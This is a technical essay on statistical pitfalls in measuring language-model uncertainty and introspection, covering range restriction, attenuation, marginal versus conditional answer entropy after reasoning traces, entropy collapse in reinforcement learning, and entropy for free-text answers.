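A correlation can also shrink without any measurement error. The standard example is an admissions test. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* describes how universities in Austria select medical applicants solely on an entrance examination. Researchers know every applicant's examination score but only the admitted students' later results, and the admitted students all have high scores.

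*Direct Selection* illustrates the effect with the SAT and ACT, two American admissions tests. In a sample of several hundred people, the scores correlated at 0.66, but among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the correlation was 0.43.

To see why, suppose that y rises with x along a straight line and that the scatter around the line is equally wide everywhere. Selecting a narrow range of x leaves the slope and the scatter unchanged, but less of the variation in y now comes from x. Call the full correlation r, and let u be the SD of x in the selected group divided by its SD in the full group. If the variance of y starts at 1, the part due to x falls from r² to r²u², while the scatter stays at 1 − r². The restricted correlation is then

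r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the same relationship in reverse, to estimate the full correlation from the restricted one. In the SAT example, u is 0.51 and the formula predicts a restricted correlation of 0.41, close to the observed 0.43.

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.1, r′ is 0.058. On 447 questions, the 95% margin of error around a correlation near zero is about 0.09, so a correlation this small would be statistically significant less than a quarter of the time. Detecting it with 80% power would take roughly 2,400 questions.

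A significant result from the smaller test would also be misleading, because the measured correlation would have to exceed 0.09 and so overstate the restricted correlation by at least 60%. Hedge and colleagues warn that noise sometimes produces correlations that are too high, and that a preference for publishing significant results then fills the literature with overestimates.

### Why the formula is only an analogy

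With thinking mode on, all 447 questions are still in the test, and reasoning changes the entropy of the model's answers to each one. The formula would apply more directly if an experimenter had instead tested the model without thinking and kept only the questions on which it was nearly certain.

Selection leaves the slope unchanged, so ten extra points on the examination predict the same improvement in later results among admitted students as among all applicants. But if reasoning divides every entropy by ten and the decisions stay the same, the slope becomes ten times as steep, because a difference of 0.1 bits now corresponds to the same difference in decisions as 1 bit did before. The correlation therefore stays at 0.5 rather than falling to 0.058.

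The analogy is closer if reasoning makes the model's internal confidence as uniform as its answers. Other influences on its decision to delegate, such as surface cues and the teammate's record, might vary as much as before, so differences in confidence would account for less of the variation in its decisions. The low correlation would then accurately reflect how little confidence affected which questions the model delegated. But it would still be poor evidence that the model couldn't use its confidence if its confidence varied more.

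*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt called a related mistake a "time-honoured fallacy". The mistake is to judge an examination by how well it ranks the people it admitted. An examination that is useful for choosing among all applicants can be nearly useless for ranking the successful ones. Similarly, a model might use its confidence to separate questions it knows from questions it doesn't, yet show little relationship between entropy and delegation when it is confident about nearly all the questions it is asked.

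Even where researchers do select cases, the formula depends on strong assumptions. It is exact when the relationship is linear with even scatter and selection depends on x alone. Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, tested the formula when neither condition holds, using the test scores of 913 schoolchildren and several simulated selection rules. When the rules kept 90% of the children, the corrected correlation was off by up to 14%. When they kept 70%, some errors reached 37%. The corrected correlation was usually still more accurate than the uncorrected one, but in one of the six data sets it was less accurate.

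A value of u = 0.1 is extreme, since keeping only the top fifth of a bell curve still leaves u at about 0.47. Entropy also cannot fall below zero, and near-certain answers cluster close to that limit, so a straight line with even scatter is unlikely to describe how entropy relates to a yes-or-no decision.

### When the decisions hardly vary

Models with a strong bias towards answering, as some had in the Delegate Game, vary little in their decisions. If a model delegates a fraction p of the questions, the standard deviation of its decisions is √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.5 when it delegates half of them, 0.22 at 5%, and 0.1 at 1%.

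A low SD alone again doesn't lower the correlation. But a decision has only two values, so when a model nearly always answers, you can't tell from its decisions whether it was barely confident enough or completely certain. If entropies follow a bell curve, the highest possible correlation is about 0.8 for a model that delegates the half of questions it is most uncertain about, 0.58 for one that delegates the most uncertain tenth, 0.47 for 5% and 0.27 for 1%. All four models would be using their uncertainty perfectly, but with different thresholds.

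These ceilings change when entropy doesn't follow a bell curve. Suppose 1% of questions have an entropy of 1 bit and the rest have an entropy of zero. If a model delegates only the uncertain 1%, the correlation between delegation and entropy is 1. If it delegates half of all questions, the correlation is at most about 0.10, even when that half includes every uncertain question. So when most entropies are near zero, delegating often can hide a relationship as effectively as delegating rarely.

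Restricting the range of both variables can lower the correlation further. In the SAT example, keeping only people who had also scored above 29 on the ACT lowered it from 0.43 to 0.25.

Experimenters can partly fix this by adjusting the teammate's accuracy until a model delegates about half the questions, but this won't work with the models that delegate least.

Another option is to use the probability that the model assigns to answering instead of its decision, as Ackerman did when he compared the game with stated confidence. This separates a narrow decision to answer from an easy one. After a reasoning trace, however, this probability may be as close to 0 or 1 as the probability of the answer, in which case it adds little information.

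### Changing the scale

A rank correlation replaces each entropy with its position in the order from lowest to highest. If thinking mode compresses the entropies unevenly but keeps them in the same order, the rank correlation is the same as it would be without the compression. Using ranks also keeps a few large values from dominating the result. But ranks can't separate questions with equal entropies, and they give a meaningless difference between two tiny entropies as much weight as a meaningful one between two large entropies.

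Log-odds stretch out the near-certain end of the scale. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so top probabilities of 0.9, 0.997 and 0.9997 become about 2.2, 5.8 and 8.1. This helps if the model's scores contain real differences that the softmax has squeezed together. If a program has rounded the two higher values to 1.00, their log-odds are infinite and the difference is lost. The stretching also magnifies small errors in the probabilities.

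Another reason to be careful with log-odds is that they can differ greatly when the best decision is the same. If the teammate is right 70% of the time, a model should answer the question itself both when its chance of being right is 99% and when it is 99.99%. If a model with perfect introspection had confidence above the teammate's accuracy on every question, it would answer them all. Its decisions wouldn't vary, so their correlation with entropy would be undefined, whatever scale entropy is measured on.

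### Harder questions and more of them

Krajcsi recommends a more varied sample for correlational studies, because it increases the true variance. For language models, the natural equivalent is to add harder questions. This works only if the model becomes less certain on them, but it may simply get them wrong with confidence. Ackerman's multiple-choice questions were already hard, yet answers in thinking mode had little entropy.

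A mixture of very easy and very hard questions would probably produce more variation in entropy, but anyone might be able to tell the two kinds apart. The controls for surface cues would then remove much of the added variance. Extreme mixtures also inflate correlations. In an example from *Direct Selection*, dropping the middle of a distribution raises the SD by 26% and increases the correlation. A correlation from such a set would show that a relationship exists, but its size couldn't be compared with that of a correlation from an ordinary set.

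Asking more questions of the same kind narrows the margin of error but leaves the correlation at 0.058. With 2,400 questions the margin is about 0.04, small enough for a test to detect a correlation of that size most of the time. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* describes attenuation, the gap between the observed and the true correlation, as one that "no mere increase in the number of observations can in any way lessen".

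Hedge and colleagues calculate how much attenuation increases the sample size a study needs. If the true correlation is 0.5 and both measures are perfectly reliable, 29 participants give 80% power. If both have a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation falls to 0.3 and the study needs 84 participants for the same power.

### Measuring the same question again

Spearman (1910) argued that a correlation is generally "of little scientific value" if it depends as much on the quality of the measurements as on the things measured. To correct for noise in entropy, an experimenter can measure it twice for every question and estimate its reliability by correlating the two sets of values. If that correlation is 0.2 and the observed correlation between entropy and the decisions is 0.22, the corrected estimate is 0.22/√0.2, or about 0.5.

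Averaging several measurements also reduces the noise. In the example with a true SD of 0.05 bits and noise of 0.1, averaging four independent measurements raises the reliability from 0.2 to 0.5 and the observed correlation from 0.22 to 0.35. Averaging sixteen raises them to 0.8 and 0.45.

Estimating reliability requires repeated measurements with independent errors. Reading the probabilities twice after the same trace would repeat any error caused by the trace or the wording, so the values would be nearly identical and reliability would seem almost perfect. Changing the wording and the order of the options avoids repeating some of these errors. Generating a new trace each time makes the measurements more independent, but it also counts variation between traces as noise, when that variation may reflect the model's uncertainty.

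A corrected correlation estimates how strongly decisions would correlate with entropy if entropy were measured without error. If entropy is a poor proxy for the internal confidence signal, the correction doesn't fix that. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker summarises advice that such corrections don't improve the measurements and are unsuitable for hypothesis tests. He adds that they can show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two variables are unrelated.

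The range-restriction correction is harder to justify here. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out that a valid correction requires accurate estimates of the variance in both the sample and the full population. Thinking mode has no obvious full population. An experimenter could use the same model's entropies with thinking off, but those come from a different process, so they aren't a wider selection of the same values. The correction also magnifies chance results. With u = 0.1, an observed correlation of 0.09, which is within the margin of error on 447 questions, becomes 0.67 after correction.

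### Interpreting a null result

A confidence interval is more informative than the statement that a correlation was not significant. If the observed correlation on 447 questions is 0.03, the 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.12, which rules out a strong relationship between the decisions and the *measured* entropy. The implied limit on the correlation with error-free entropy depends on the reliability of the entropy measurement. If the decisions contain no noise, the upper limit of 0.12 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.13 when the reliability is 0.96, 0.27 when it is 0.2, and 0.6 when it is 0.04. The null result is therefore evidence that the model hardly uses whatever entropy reflects if the reliability is 0.96, but a strong relationship remains possible if it is 0.04.

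Ackerman calculated his intervals by bootstrap resampling, repeatedly drawing new samples from the questions and recalculating the correlation. The intervals show how much the result depends on which questions were in the set, but every new sample reuses the same noisy entropies. The intervals therefore don't correct for attenuation, and interpreting a null result in thinking mode would require a separate estimate of reliability.

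An experimenter could also check whether the test could have found a relationship. If a model shows a significant correlation with thinking off, the experimenter could compress those entropies to the range seen with thinking on, then add the rounding and stray values found there. If the correlation remains, low variance is a poor explanation for a null result with thinking on. If it disappears, the test couldn't have detected even a relationship known to exist. Krajcsi accepts that when researchers can't reduce the noise or increase the variance, they sometimes have to give up on studying a question the way they had planned.

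## Why answers given after reasoning are nearly certain

A reasoning trace usually contains the answer before the model gives its final answer, so a probability of 0.998 on B mostly reflects how reliably the model copies the letter. The probabilities at the end of one trace give almost no information about whether another trace on the same question would also end in B.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

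Write q for the question, R for the trace and A for the answer. The model first draws a trace r with probability p(r|q), then an answer a with probability p(a|q,r). The overall probability of an answer is a sum over every trace the model might have written. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, call this the answer marginal:

p(a|q) = Σ_r p(r|q) p(a|q,r)

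Its entropy is the marginal answer entropy, H(A|q) = −Σ_a p(a|q) log₂ p(a|q). Replacing the first p(a|q) in this formula with the sum over traces gives

H(A|q) = −Σ_r p(r|q) Σ_a p(a|q,r) log₂ p(a|q)

For any trace, log₂ p(a|q) equals log₂ p(a|q,r) minus log₂ [p(a|q,r) / p(a|q)]. Substituting this splits the total into two parts:

H(A|q) = H(A|q,R) + I(A;R|q)

The answer's entropy given only the question q is the sum of two parts. The first is the conditional entropy of the answer a given the trace r, averaged over traces. The second is the mutual information between answer and trace, which is the average of log₂ [p(a|q,r) / p(a|q)]. It measures how much better you can predict the answer after seeing the trace, and it is never negative.

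So on average the conditional entropy can't exceed the marginal entropy, although the entropy after a single trace can. Suppose nine traces in ten make B certain and the tenth leaves B and C equally likely. The entropy after that tenth trace is 1 bit, while the marginal entropy is about 0.29 bits.

The entropy of the complete output, trace and answer together, is H(A|q) + H(R|A,q). The second term measures how much the wording of the derivation varies for a given answer. Arzhantsev and colleagues object to methods that favour the most probable complete output because these make different derivations of the same answer compete with each other.

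### An example with ten traces

Suppose a model has ten equally likely traces for a question. Six end in B, three in C and one in D. After each trace, the model gives that trace's answer a probability of 0.998 and splits the remaining 0.002 equally among the other three letters.

| | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a trace ending in B | 0.0007 | 0.998 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.02 |
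| After a trace ending in C | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.998 | 0.0007 | 0.02 |
| After a trace ending in D | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.998 | 0.02 |
| Over all ten traces | 0.0007 | 0.599 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.30 |

The mutual information is 1.28 bits, or 98% of the total. Nearly all the uncertainty is about which trace the model writes.

Suppose all ten traces on a second question end in B. The marginal entropy is 0.02 bits, so the model's answer varies far less than on the first question. But an experimenter who reads the token probabilities after one trace gets an entropy of 0.02 bits for both questions.

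Raising the temperature when the model picks its final letter doesn't help distinguish the two questions. At temperature 2, the probability of 0.998 falls to 0.93 and the entropy rises to 0.49 bits for both. The softmax can only rescale differences that are already in the scores, and in this example the scores after a trace ending in B are the same however the other nine traces ended. In a real model, the leftover 0.002 might favour C, and a higher temperature would magnify that preference, but there is no reason to expect that preference to reflect the share of traces that end in C.

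Sampling whole traces recovers the difference if the experimenter then compares the answers with each other. Monte Carlo sequence entropy, a common measure, doesn't make this comparison. It samples several outputs and averages how improbable each one was. When researchers apply it only to the answer that follows each trace, the result for the first question is about 0.003 bits, because every sampled answer had a probability of 0.998 after its own trace. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) points out that the value can be low even when the sampled answers differ, if the model was sure of each one individually.

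### Which entropy a test of introspection should use

In thinking mode, a model in Ackerman's Delegate Game writes one trace for its baseline answer and another when it decides whether to delegate. The two traces are sampled independently given the question, so whatever made the baseline trace end with a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.998 doesn't affect the later decision and adds noise to the conditional entropy.

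When the runs are separate, the decision can correlate only with a property of the question that recurs across runs. The marginal entropy is such a property by definition, so it is the better measure in this case, even though sampling takes more compute and adds error.

Using the marginal entropy over reasoning traces also changes what the test measures. A model that has just written a trace ending in C may have no information that six of its ten possible traces end in B. If its decisions don't follow the marginal entropy, the model can't tell how its other attempts would have gone, but it might still be sensitive to weaknesses in the attempt it made.

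An experimenter could test that by having the model answer and decide in the same run. The entropy would then be conditioned on the trace that led to the decision. But it would hardly vary, and an outside reader could also see any hesitation written in the trace.

A third option is to measure the marginal entropy with thinking on but have the model decide with thinking off, so that the decision can't draw on a written attempt. If the decisions correlated with the entropy after controlling for surface cues, that would suggest the model can anticipate how consistent its reasoning will be.

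The distribution of a model's answers with thinking off need not resemble the marginal distribution of its answers across reasoning traces, so measuring entropy with thinking off may be simpler but can give a different result. On a long multiplication, a model may spread its probability over many numbers when it answers at once, yet reach the same product in every trace. On a trick question, it may put nearly all its probability on the obvious answer at first but give varied answers after reasoning.

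### Following the answer along a trace

The account so far predicts that uncertainty about the answer falls as the trace grows. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*. They cut a trace at regular points, let the model finish it many times from each cut, and recorded how often it arrived at each answer. They call the resulting series of distributions an answer-distribution trajectory. The first distribution, taken before any of the trace, estimates the answer marginal, and the last, taken after the whole trace, estimates the conditional distribution.

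In the ten-trace example, a trajectory would start with probabilities of roughly 0.60 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.10 for D, and end with 0.998 on one of them. The researchers also convert entropy into an effective number of answers, which is 2 raised to the entropy in bits. In this example, that number would fall from about 2.5 to 1.02.

Each distribution in a trajectory is the average of the distributions one token later, weighted by how likely the model is to write each token. So the entropy, averaged over the possible next tokens, can only fall or stay the same. The average fall over the whole trace equals the mutual information I(A;R|q). Entropy can still rise within an individual trace, for instance when the model writes a correction that makes other answers likely again.

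The study tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters on four sets of arithmetic, algebra and science questions. For each question, a model wrote one trace at temperature 0.7, and the researchers sampled 16 continuations at every sixteenth token. They counted a model as committed from the point after which at least 80% of continuations gave the same answer through to the end of the trace. Models tuned to follow instructions committed earlier than their untuned versions, and their continuations gave fewer different answers. With a higher temperature throughout the trace, models committed later and their continuations gave more different answers.

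About 64% of the total variance in commitment times came from variation within a single model on a single set of questions, and the rest came from differences between models and tasks. So traces that all end near certainty can differ widely in how long the answer stayed undecided, and a measure taken partway through could detect this. Such a measure would still need care, because the leading answer often differed between traces with almost the same entropy curve.

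These results describe the middle of a trace better than its end. The estimated entropy is zero if all 16 continuations agree and 0.34 bits if one differs, so the method is too coarse to measure a value of 0.02. The traces were also short, limited to 600 tokens. The paper classifies only one of the 16 models as trained for reasoning by reinforcement learning, and such models often write much more. One averaged 1,373 tokens on visual mathematics questions in the experiments of Welch and colleagues.

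### Forcing an early answer

*Think or Not?* (2025) tracked the answers of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, using less compute than sampling continuations requires. After each paragraph of the trace, the researchers inserted a prompt for the final answer and read the probabilities of the candidate answers. This shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there, whereas sampled continuations show where its reasoning would lead. The probabilities of forced answers aren't averages of the later probabilities, so their entropy can rise even on average. On ProntoQA, a set of logic questions with two possible answers, the entropy rose and then fell.

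The paper also tests QwQ-32B without its usual reasoning, by filling the trace with one sentence saying the question was simple. It reports that skipping the reasoning typically led to lower final confidence, and also that it led to higher final confidence on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Both findings can hold if CommonsenseQA is an exception.

Neither statement shows whether reasoning makes answers more certain, because the paper plots confidence as the probability of the *correct* answer. A model that is certain of a wrong answer scores close to zero, so reasoning could raise this figure just by making more answers right.

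Even before any reasoning, QwQ-32B's forced answers had lower entropy on questions it went on to get right, especially on two knowledge-heavy sets. When the researchers stopped the reasoning as soon as entropy fell below a threshold, the model used 50.8% fewer tokens with no loss of average accuracy. Much of a typical trace therefore comes after the answer has settled, so an experimenter who wants entropy to vary should measure it before then.

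### When a narrow range is partly arithmetic

Results in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) seem to fit this account. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 300 school mathematics problems step by step. A confidence score based on token probabilities was between 0.802 and 0.818 for every problem, while agreement among five sampled answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.75.

Both ranges come from the first step of the solution, though, when the answer should still be open. The token-based score also measures how probable the words of that step were, not how probable the answer was. Its range is narrow partly because of the formula, 1/(1 + e^−(x + 1.5)), where x is the average log-probability. Since x can't exceed zero, the score can't exceed 0.818. Without this transformation, average token probabilities ran from 0.906 to 1.000. Zhao acknowledges that the compression depends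 on the chosen formula.

The range for agreement is also puzzling. The most common of five answers can only have a share of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the reported limits presumably involve some averaging or adjustment.

The wider range didn't make agreement more informative. Its rank correlation with correctness was 0.08, which was not statistically significant. Compressing a score doesn't change the order of the problems, so the token-based score could still reach a significant correlation of 0.17 with a range of only 0.016.

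Zhao then sampled five answers after every step. When entropy never rose from one step to the next, the final answer was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% otherwise. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness, and wrong solutions lost slightly more entropy than right ones. So the model became more certain whether or not its final answer was right. The size of the 22-point gap in accuracy is less certain, because it shrank to 11.5 points in a larger run on all 1,319 problems in the set. Overall accuracy in that run was about 90% instead of 63%, a difference too large for random sampling to explain.

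### Implicit answer conditioning

Welch and colleagues call this effect implicit answer conditioning. As a reasoning trace converges on a conclusion, it raises the probability of the answer tokens before the model has written them. The answer's probability then measures agreement with the trace rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

The researchers tested models that take both images and text on questions about pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet), general knowledge about photographs (OK-VQA), university-level problems (MMMU-Pro-Vision) and visual mathematics (MathVista). Four models from the Gemma, InternVL and Qwen families answered with and without a prompt to reason first. They also tested a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason.

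The prediction rejection ratio scores a confidence measure by how quickly errors disappear when the least confident answers are discarded first, compared with a perfect ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a negative score is worse than random. The table gives this ratio for two measures on Qwen3-VL-8B: the entropy of the answer's tokens after one reasoning trace, and the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the most common one.

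| Questions | Measure | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Token entropy | 0.735 | 0.205 | 0.086 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | Token entropy | 0.510 | 0.174 | 0.065 |
| OK-VQA | Agreement | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Token entropy | 0.479 | 0.376 | 0.403 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Agreement | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
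| MathVista | Token entropy | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 |
| MathVista | Agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Token entropy, which is conditional on the reasoning, ranked answers less well after reasoning on all four sets. Agreement, which depends on the marginal distribution over answers, ranked them better on three. On MathVista the two measures moved in opposite directions even though prompted reasoning raised accuracy from 64% to 70%. The paper describes agreement as reliable on every set, but this is too favorable for the pet photographs, where agreement's ratio halved and reasoning didn't improve accuracy.

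Trace length alone can't have inflated confidence, because longer traces went with lower confidence. Confidence was higher when the trace mentioned the final answer more often, even among wrong answers.

They then took 3,900 OK-VQA questions on which the trace contained the model's final answer, masked every mention of that answer in the trace, and recalculated its probability. The answer stayed the same, so accuracy couldn't change. The rejection ratio for the answer's probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

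This is strong evidence that explicit mentions cause much of the problem on short factual questions. The evidence is weaker for mathematics, where masking answers had a similar benefit but masking random tokens did considerable damage, perhaps because a mathematical trace with gaps is no longer a usable argument.

The ranking gets worse because confidence rises by different amounts for different questions. The researchers emphasise that it rises about equally for right and wrong answers, but this doesn't fully explain the change, since equal gains for every answer would leave the ranking the same. An answer that starts at 0.55 and one that starts at 0.95 may both finish at about 0.99. Chance differences in the trace's wording, a kind of noise that doesn't shrink when entropy does, then determine which ranks higher.

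*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses a related measure for traces that a model writes towards an answer it already has. The measure is the share of the answer's surprisal, −log₂ p, that the trace removes. If an answer has a probability of 0.25 without the trace (2 bits) and 0.998 with it (0.003 bits), the trace removes 99.9% of the surprisal. The paper treats a disproportionately high score as a sign that the trace simply encodes the answer. It also notes that sound reasoning makes an answer more predictable, so a high score alone can't show whether the trace derives the answer or only states it.

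### How training concentrates probability

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual way to train reasoning models, software checks each final answer. The reward depends on whether the model's sampled answer is right, not on whether its probabilities reflect its uncertainty. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in a group, and the answer is B for 60% of them and C for 40%. If it spreads its answers in the same proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always answers B, it is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty even when its information doesn't justify it.

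In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the model writes a group of responses to each question. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the reward is 1 for a right response and −1 for a wrong one, and six of eight responses are right, each right response has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Every token has the same advantage as the response it belongs to. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

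A model's entropy often falls steeply during reinforcement learning, which researchers call entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. A model samples its most probable tokens most often, so when a response succeeds, the update mostly strengthens tokens that were already likely.

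Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, refine this. In their approximation, the effect of a token with probability p and advantage A on the entropy H at its position is proportional to

−A p(1 − p)(log₂ p + H)

When the advantage is positive, an update lowers entropy if the token's probability p is above 2^−H and raises it if p is below. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy H is 1.26 bits and the threshold is 0.42. Rewarding the 0.70 token therefore lowers entropy, while rewarding the 0.20 token raises it. A negative advantage reverses these effects, so penalising a confident mistake raises entropy and penalising a rare one lowers it. Entropy collapses when the updates that lower it consistently outweigh those that raise it.

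An earlier account by Cui and colleagues in 2025 also starts from the link between probability and advantage. According to Jin and colleagues, it attributes the loss of entropy to tokens for which the two have a strong positive covariance, meaning that the model's likelier choices tend to be its more successful ones. The account's accuracy is disputed. Hao and colleagues compared its estimates of entropy change with the actual changes during training and found correlations of 0.05 or less, against about 0.4 for their own formula. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that a covariance approximation predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of a model, with a correlation of 0.97. The formulas may differ, and changes over a long interval are probably easier to predict than those at a single update. The disagreement matters little here, since in all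 three accounts training strengthens the model's existing tendencies when they succeed.

### Collapse is avoidable

Some theory suggests that a model must give up entropy to improve. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025), building on the work of Cui and colleagues, derives the approximation

average reward ≈ b − a e^H

where a and b are constants. If a is positive, reward is highest when entropy reaches zero. The derivation assumes, among other things, that the ideal trained model earns the full reward on every question.

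Jin and colleagues found that this trade isn't necessary in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems in many ways, and the table shows some of the results. Accuracy is averaged over five mathematics tests, with 64 attempts per problem. Entropy is the average per token, presumably in natural-log units, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

| Training | Entropy afterwards | Accuracy |
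|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.37 | 20.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or above | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or below | 0.884 | 42.7% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Bonus when entropy falls below its starting value | 0.309 | 45.4% |
| Less weight on positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7% |

Training only on successes collapsed entropy, and training only on failures more than doubled it. This supports the explanation based on positive advantages. Three of the other methods kept entropy at ten to thirty times GRPO's level with about the same accuracy. The accuracy differences, a point or so, are too small to rank the methods.

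GRPO's clipping limit stops rewarding further increases in a token's probability once it has grown by more than 20% in one round of updates. A probability of 0.01 can then rise only to about 0.012, which holds back rare but successful choices. Raising the limit to 28% loosens that restriction. Hao and colleagues instead prevented collapse by giving less weight to tokens that they predicted, using a formula, would change entropy sharply. They report that this worked on models of several sizes and families.

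Collapse seems to go together with overconfidence. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its right responses a higher average token probability than its wrong ones. Training with GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap. Jin and colleagues call this miscalibration, although in the terms used here a narrower gap is a loss of discrimination.

The team then varied a setting that rewards or penalises entropy. Penalising entropy made both the collapse and the overconfidence worse, rewarding it reduced both, and the four versions ranked in the same order on both measures. Because the team controlled the setting, this is better evidence than a correlation between unrelated models. But it comes from only four versions of one model, and the team claims only "a potential correlation".

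### Low token entropy and varied answers

These training studies average entropy over every token in a response, so their figures aren't answer entropies. The two are related because the mutual information between trace and answer can't exceed the entropy of the trace. If training made a model write the same trace every time, its marginal answer entropy would fall to the conditional value, and sampling more traces would reveal no additional answer entropy.

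Current evidence suggests that training doesn't go that far. Even the collapsed average entropy of 0.018 nats per token adds up to about 26 bits over 1,000 tokens, and a choice among four options needs at most 2 bits.

The answers still varied between attempts. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the model that Jin and colleagues trained with plain GRPO was right on 31% of its attempts, but it solved 63% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. These figures would be equal if it had given the same answer to a problem every time. The marginal answer entropy on many problems must therefore have stayed well above zero while the average token entropy was close to zero.

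### Separating the trace from the training

In the comparison by Welch and colleagues, the first two columns hold training constant because they come from the same Qwen3-VL-8B model, prompted to reason in only one of them. With reasoning, token entropy became much less useful for ranking answers on three of the four sets and somewhat less useful on the fourth. A reasoning trace can therefore cause the problem without any extra training.

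It is harder to say whether training adds to the decline. The reasoning-trained version did even worse than the prompted one on three sets, but slightly better on MMMU-Pro-Vision. It also wrote much longer traces, averaging 1,373 tokens on MathVista against 168 for the prompted model, so the further decline could come from the training itself or from the extra reasoning.

To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, with no reasoning trace in either case. Welch and colleagues have no results for their reasoning-trained model without a trace. *Think or Not?* tested QwQ-32B with and without thinking, though the no-thinking mode still contained a sentence of filler. Ackerman also tested two Gemini models both ways in the Second Chance Game. These comparisons vary the trace but leave the training unchanged.

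A full comparison would measure conditional and marginal entropy on the same questions for one model before and after reinforcement learning, with and without a trace. The outcome would affect how to test for introspection. If near-certainty comes mainly from the trace, sampling several traces per question restores the missing variation. If training has also made the traces more alike, marginal entropy will vary less too, and the experimenter will need questions that the model still answers differently from one attempt to the next.

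## What entropy could mean for a short answer in free text

Sampling several answers to a question reveals the model's uncertainty only if the experimenter can tell which answers are the same. With lettered options, the experimenter can compare the letters. When the model writes its own answer, someone has to decide whether "16 May 2011" and "May 2011" count as the same answer, and the entropy depends on that decision.

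### What the four letters provide

Calculating entropy requires a fixed list of outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. The letters A to D meet this condition once the experimenter rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Most other problems in machine learning also meet it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of image classification, where a picture in class 17 isn't also in class 29. But in free text, an answer usually means the same as many other answers.

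An experimenter can still make a list by sorting the possible answers into groups and treating each group as one outcome. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, notes that the groups are separate only if the rule for "same answer" is an equivalence relation. Every answer must match itself, every match must hold in both directions, and if *a* matches *b* and *b* matches *c*, then *a* must match *c*. Requiring identical text meets all three conditions, but it treats "May 16, 2011" and "16 May 2011" as different answers. Many looser rules also meet them, and the definition of entropy does not determine which rule to use.

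Suppose a model is asked ten times when a software update was released. It answers "May 16, 2011" four times, "16 May 2011" twice, "May 2011" twice, "2011" once and "June 2011" once. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that these shares are the model's exact probabilities and that each word, number and comma is one token.

### Measures built from tokens

The simplest measure is the entropy of the first token:

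H₁ = −Σ_v p(v|q) log₂ p(v|q)

Here q is the question and v runs over the whole vocabulary. In the example, the first token is "May" with probability 0.6, "16" with 0.2, and "2011" and "June" with 0.1 each, so the entropy is 1.57 bits. This calculation groups "May 16, 2011" with "May 2011" because they start with the same word, but separates it from "16 May 2011", which is the same date. It can also group answers that mean different things. If the model starts every answer with "The", the first-token entropy is zero, even if some answers name the Beatles and others name the Kinks.

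Using every token avoids the dependence on the opening. For an answer a with L tokens, the average token entropy is

(1/L) Σ_i H(token i | q, a₁ … a_(i−1))

*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists both this average and the maximum token entropy. In the example, the first token has an entropy of 1.57 bits. After "May", the next token is "16" two times in three and "2011" otherwise, which adds 0.92 bits. All the other tokens are certain. The average is therefore 0.62 bits for "May 16, 2011", 0.52 for "16 May 2011" and 1.57 for "2011". The same model gets three different values on the same question, two of them for the same date. The shortest answer gets the highest value because it has no predictable tokens to bring the average down. The maximum is 1.57 bits for every answer, but it still mixes the choice of date with the choice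 of date format.

### Measures built from the whole answer

The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities:

p(a|q) = Π_i p(a_i | q, a₁ … a_(i−1))

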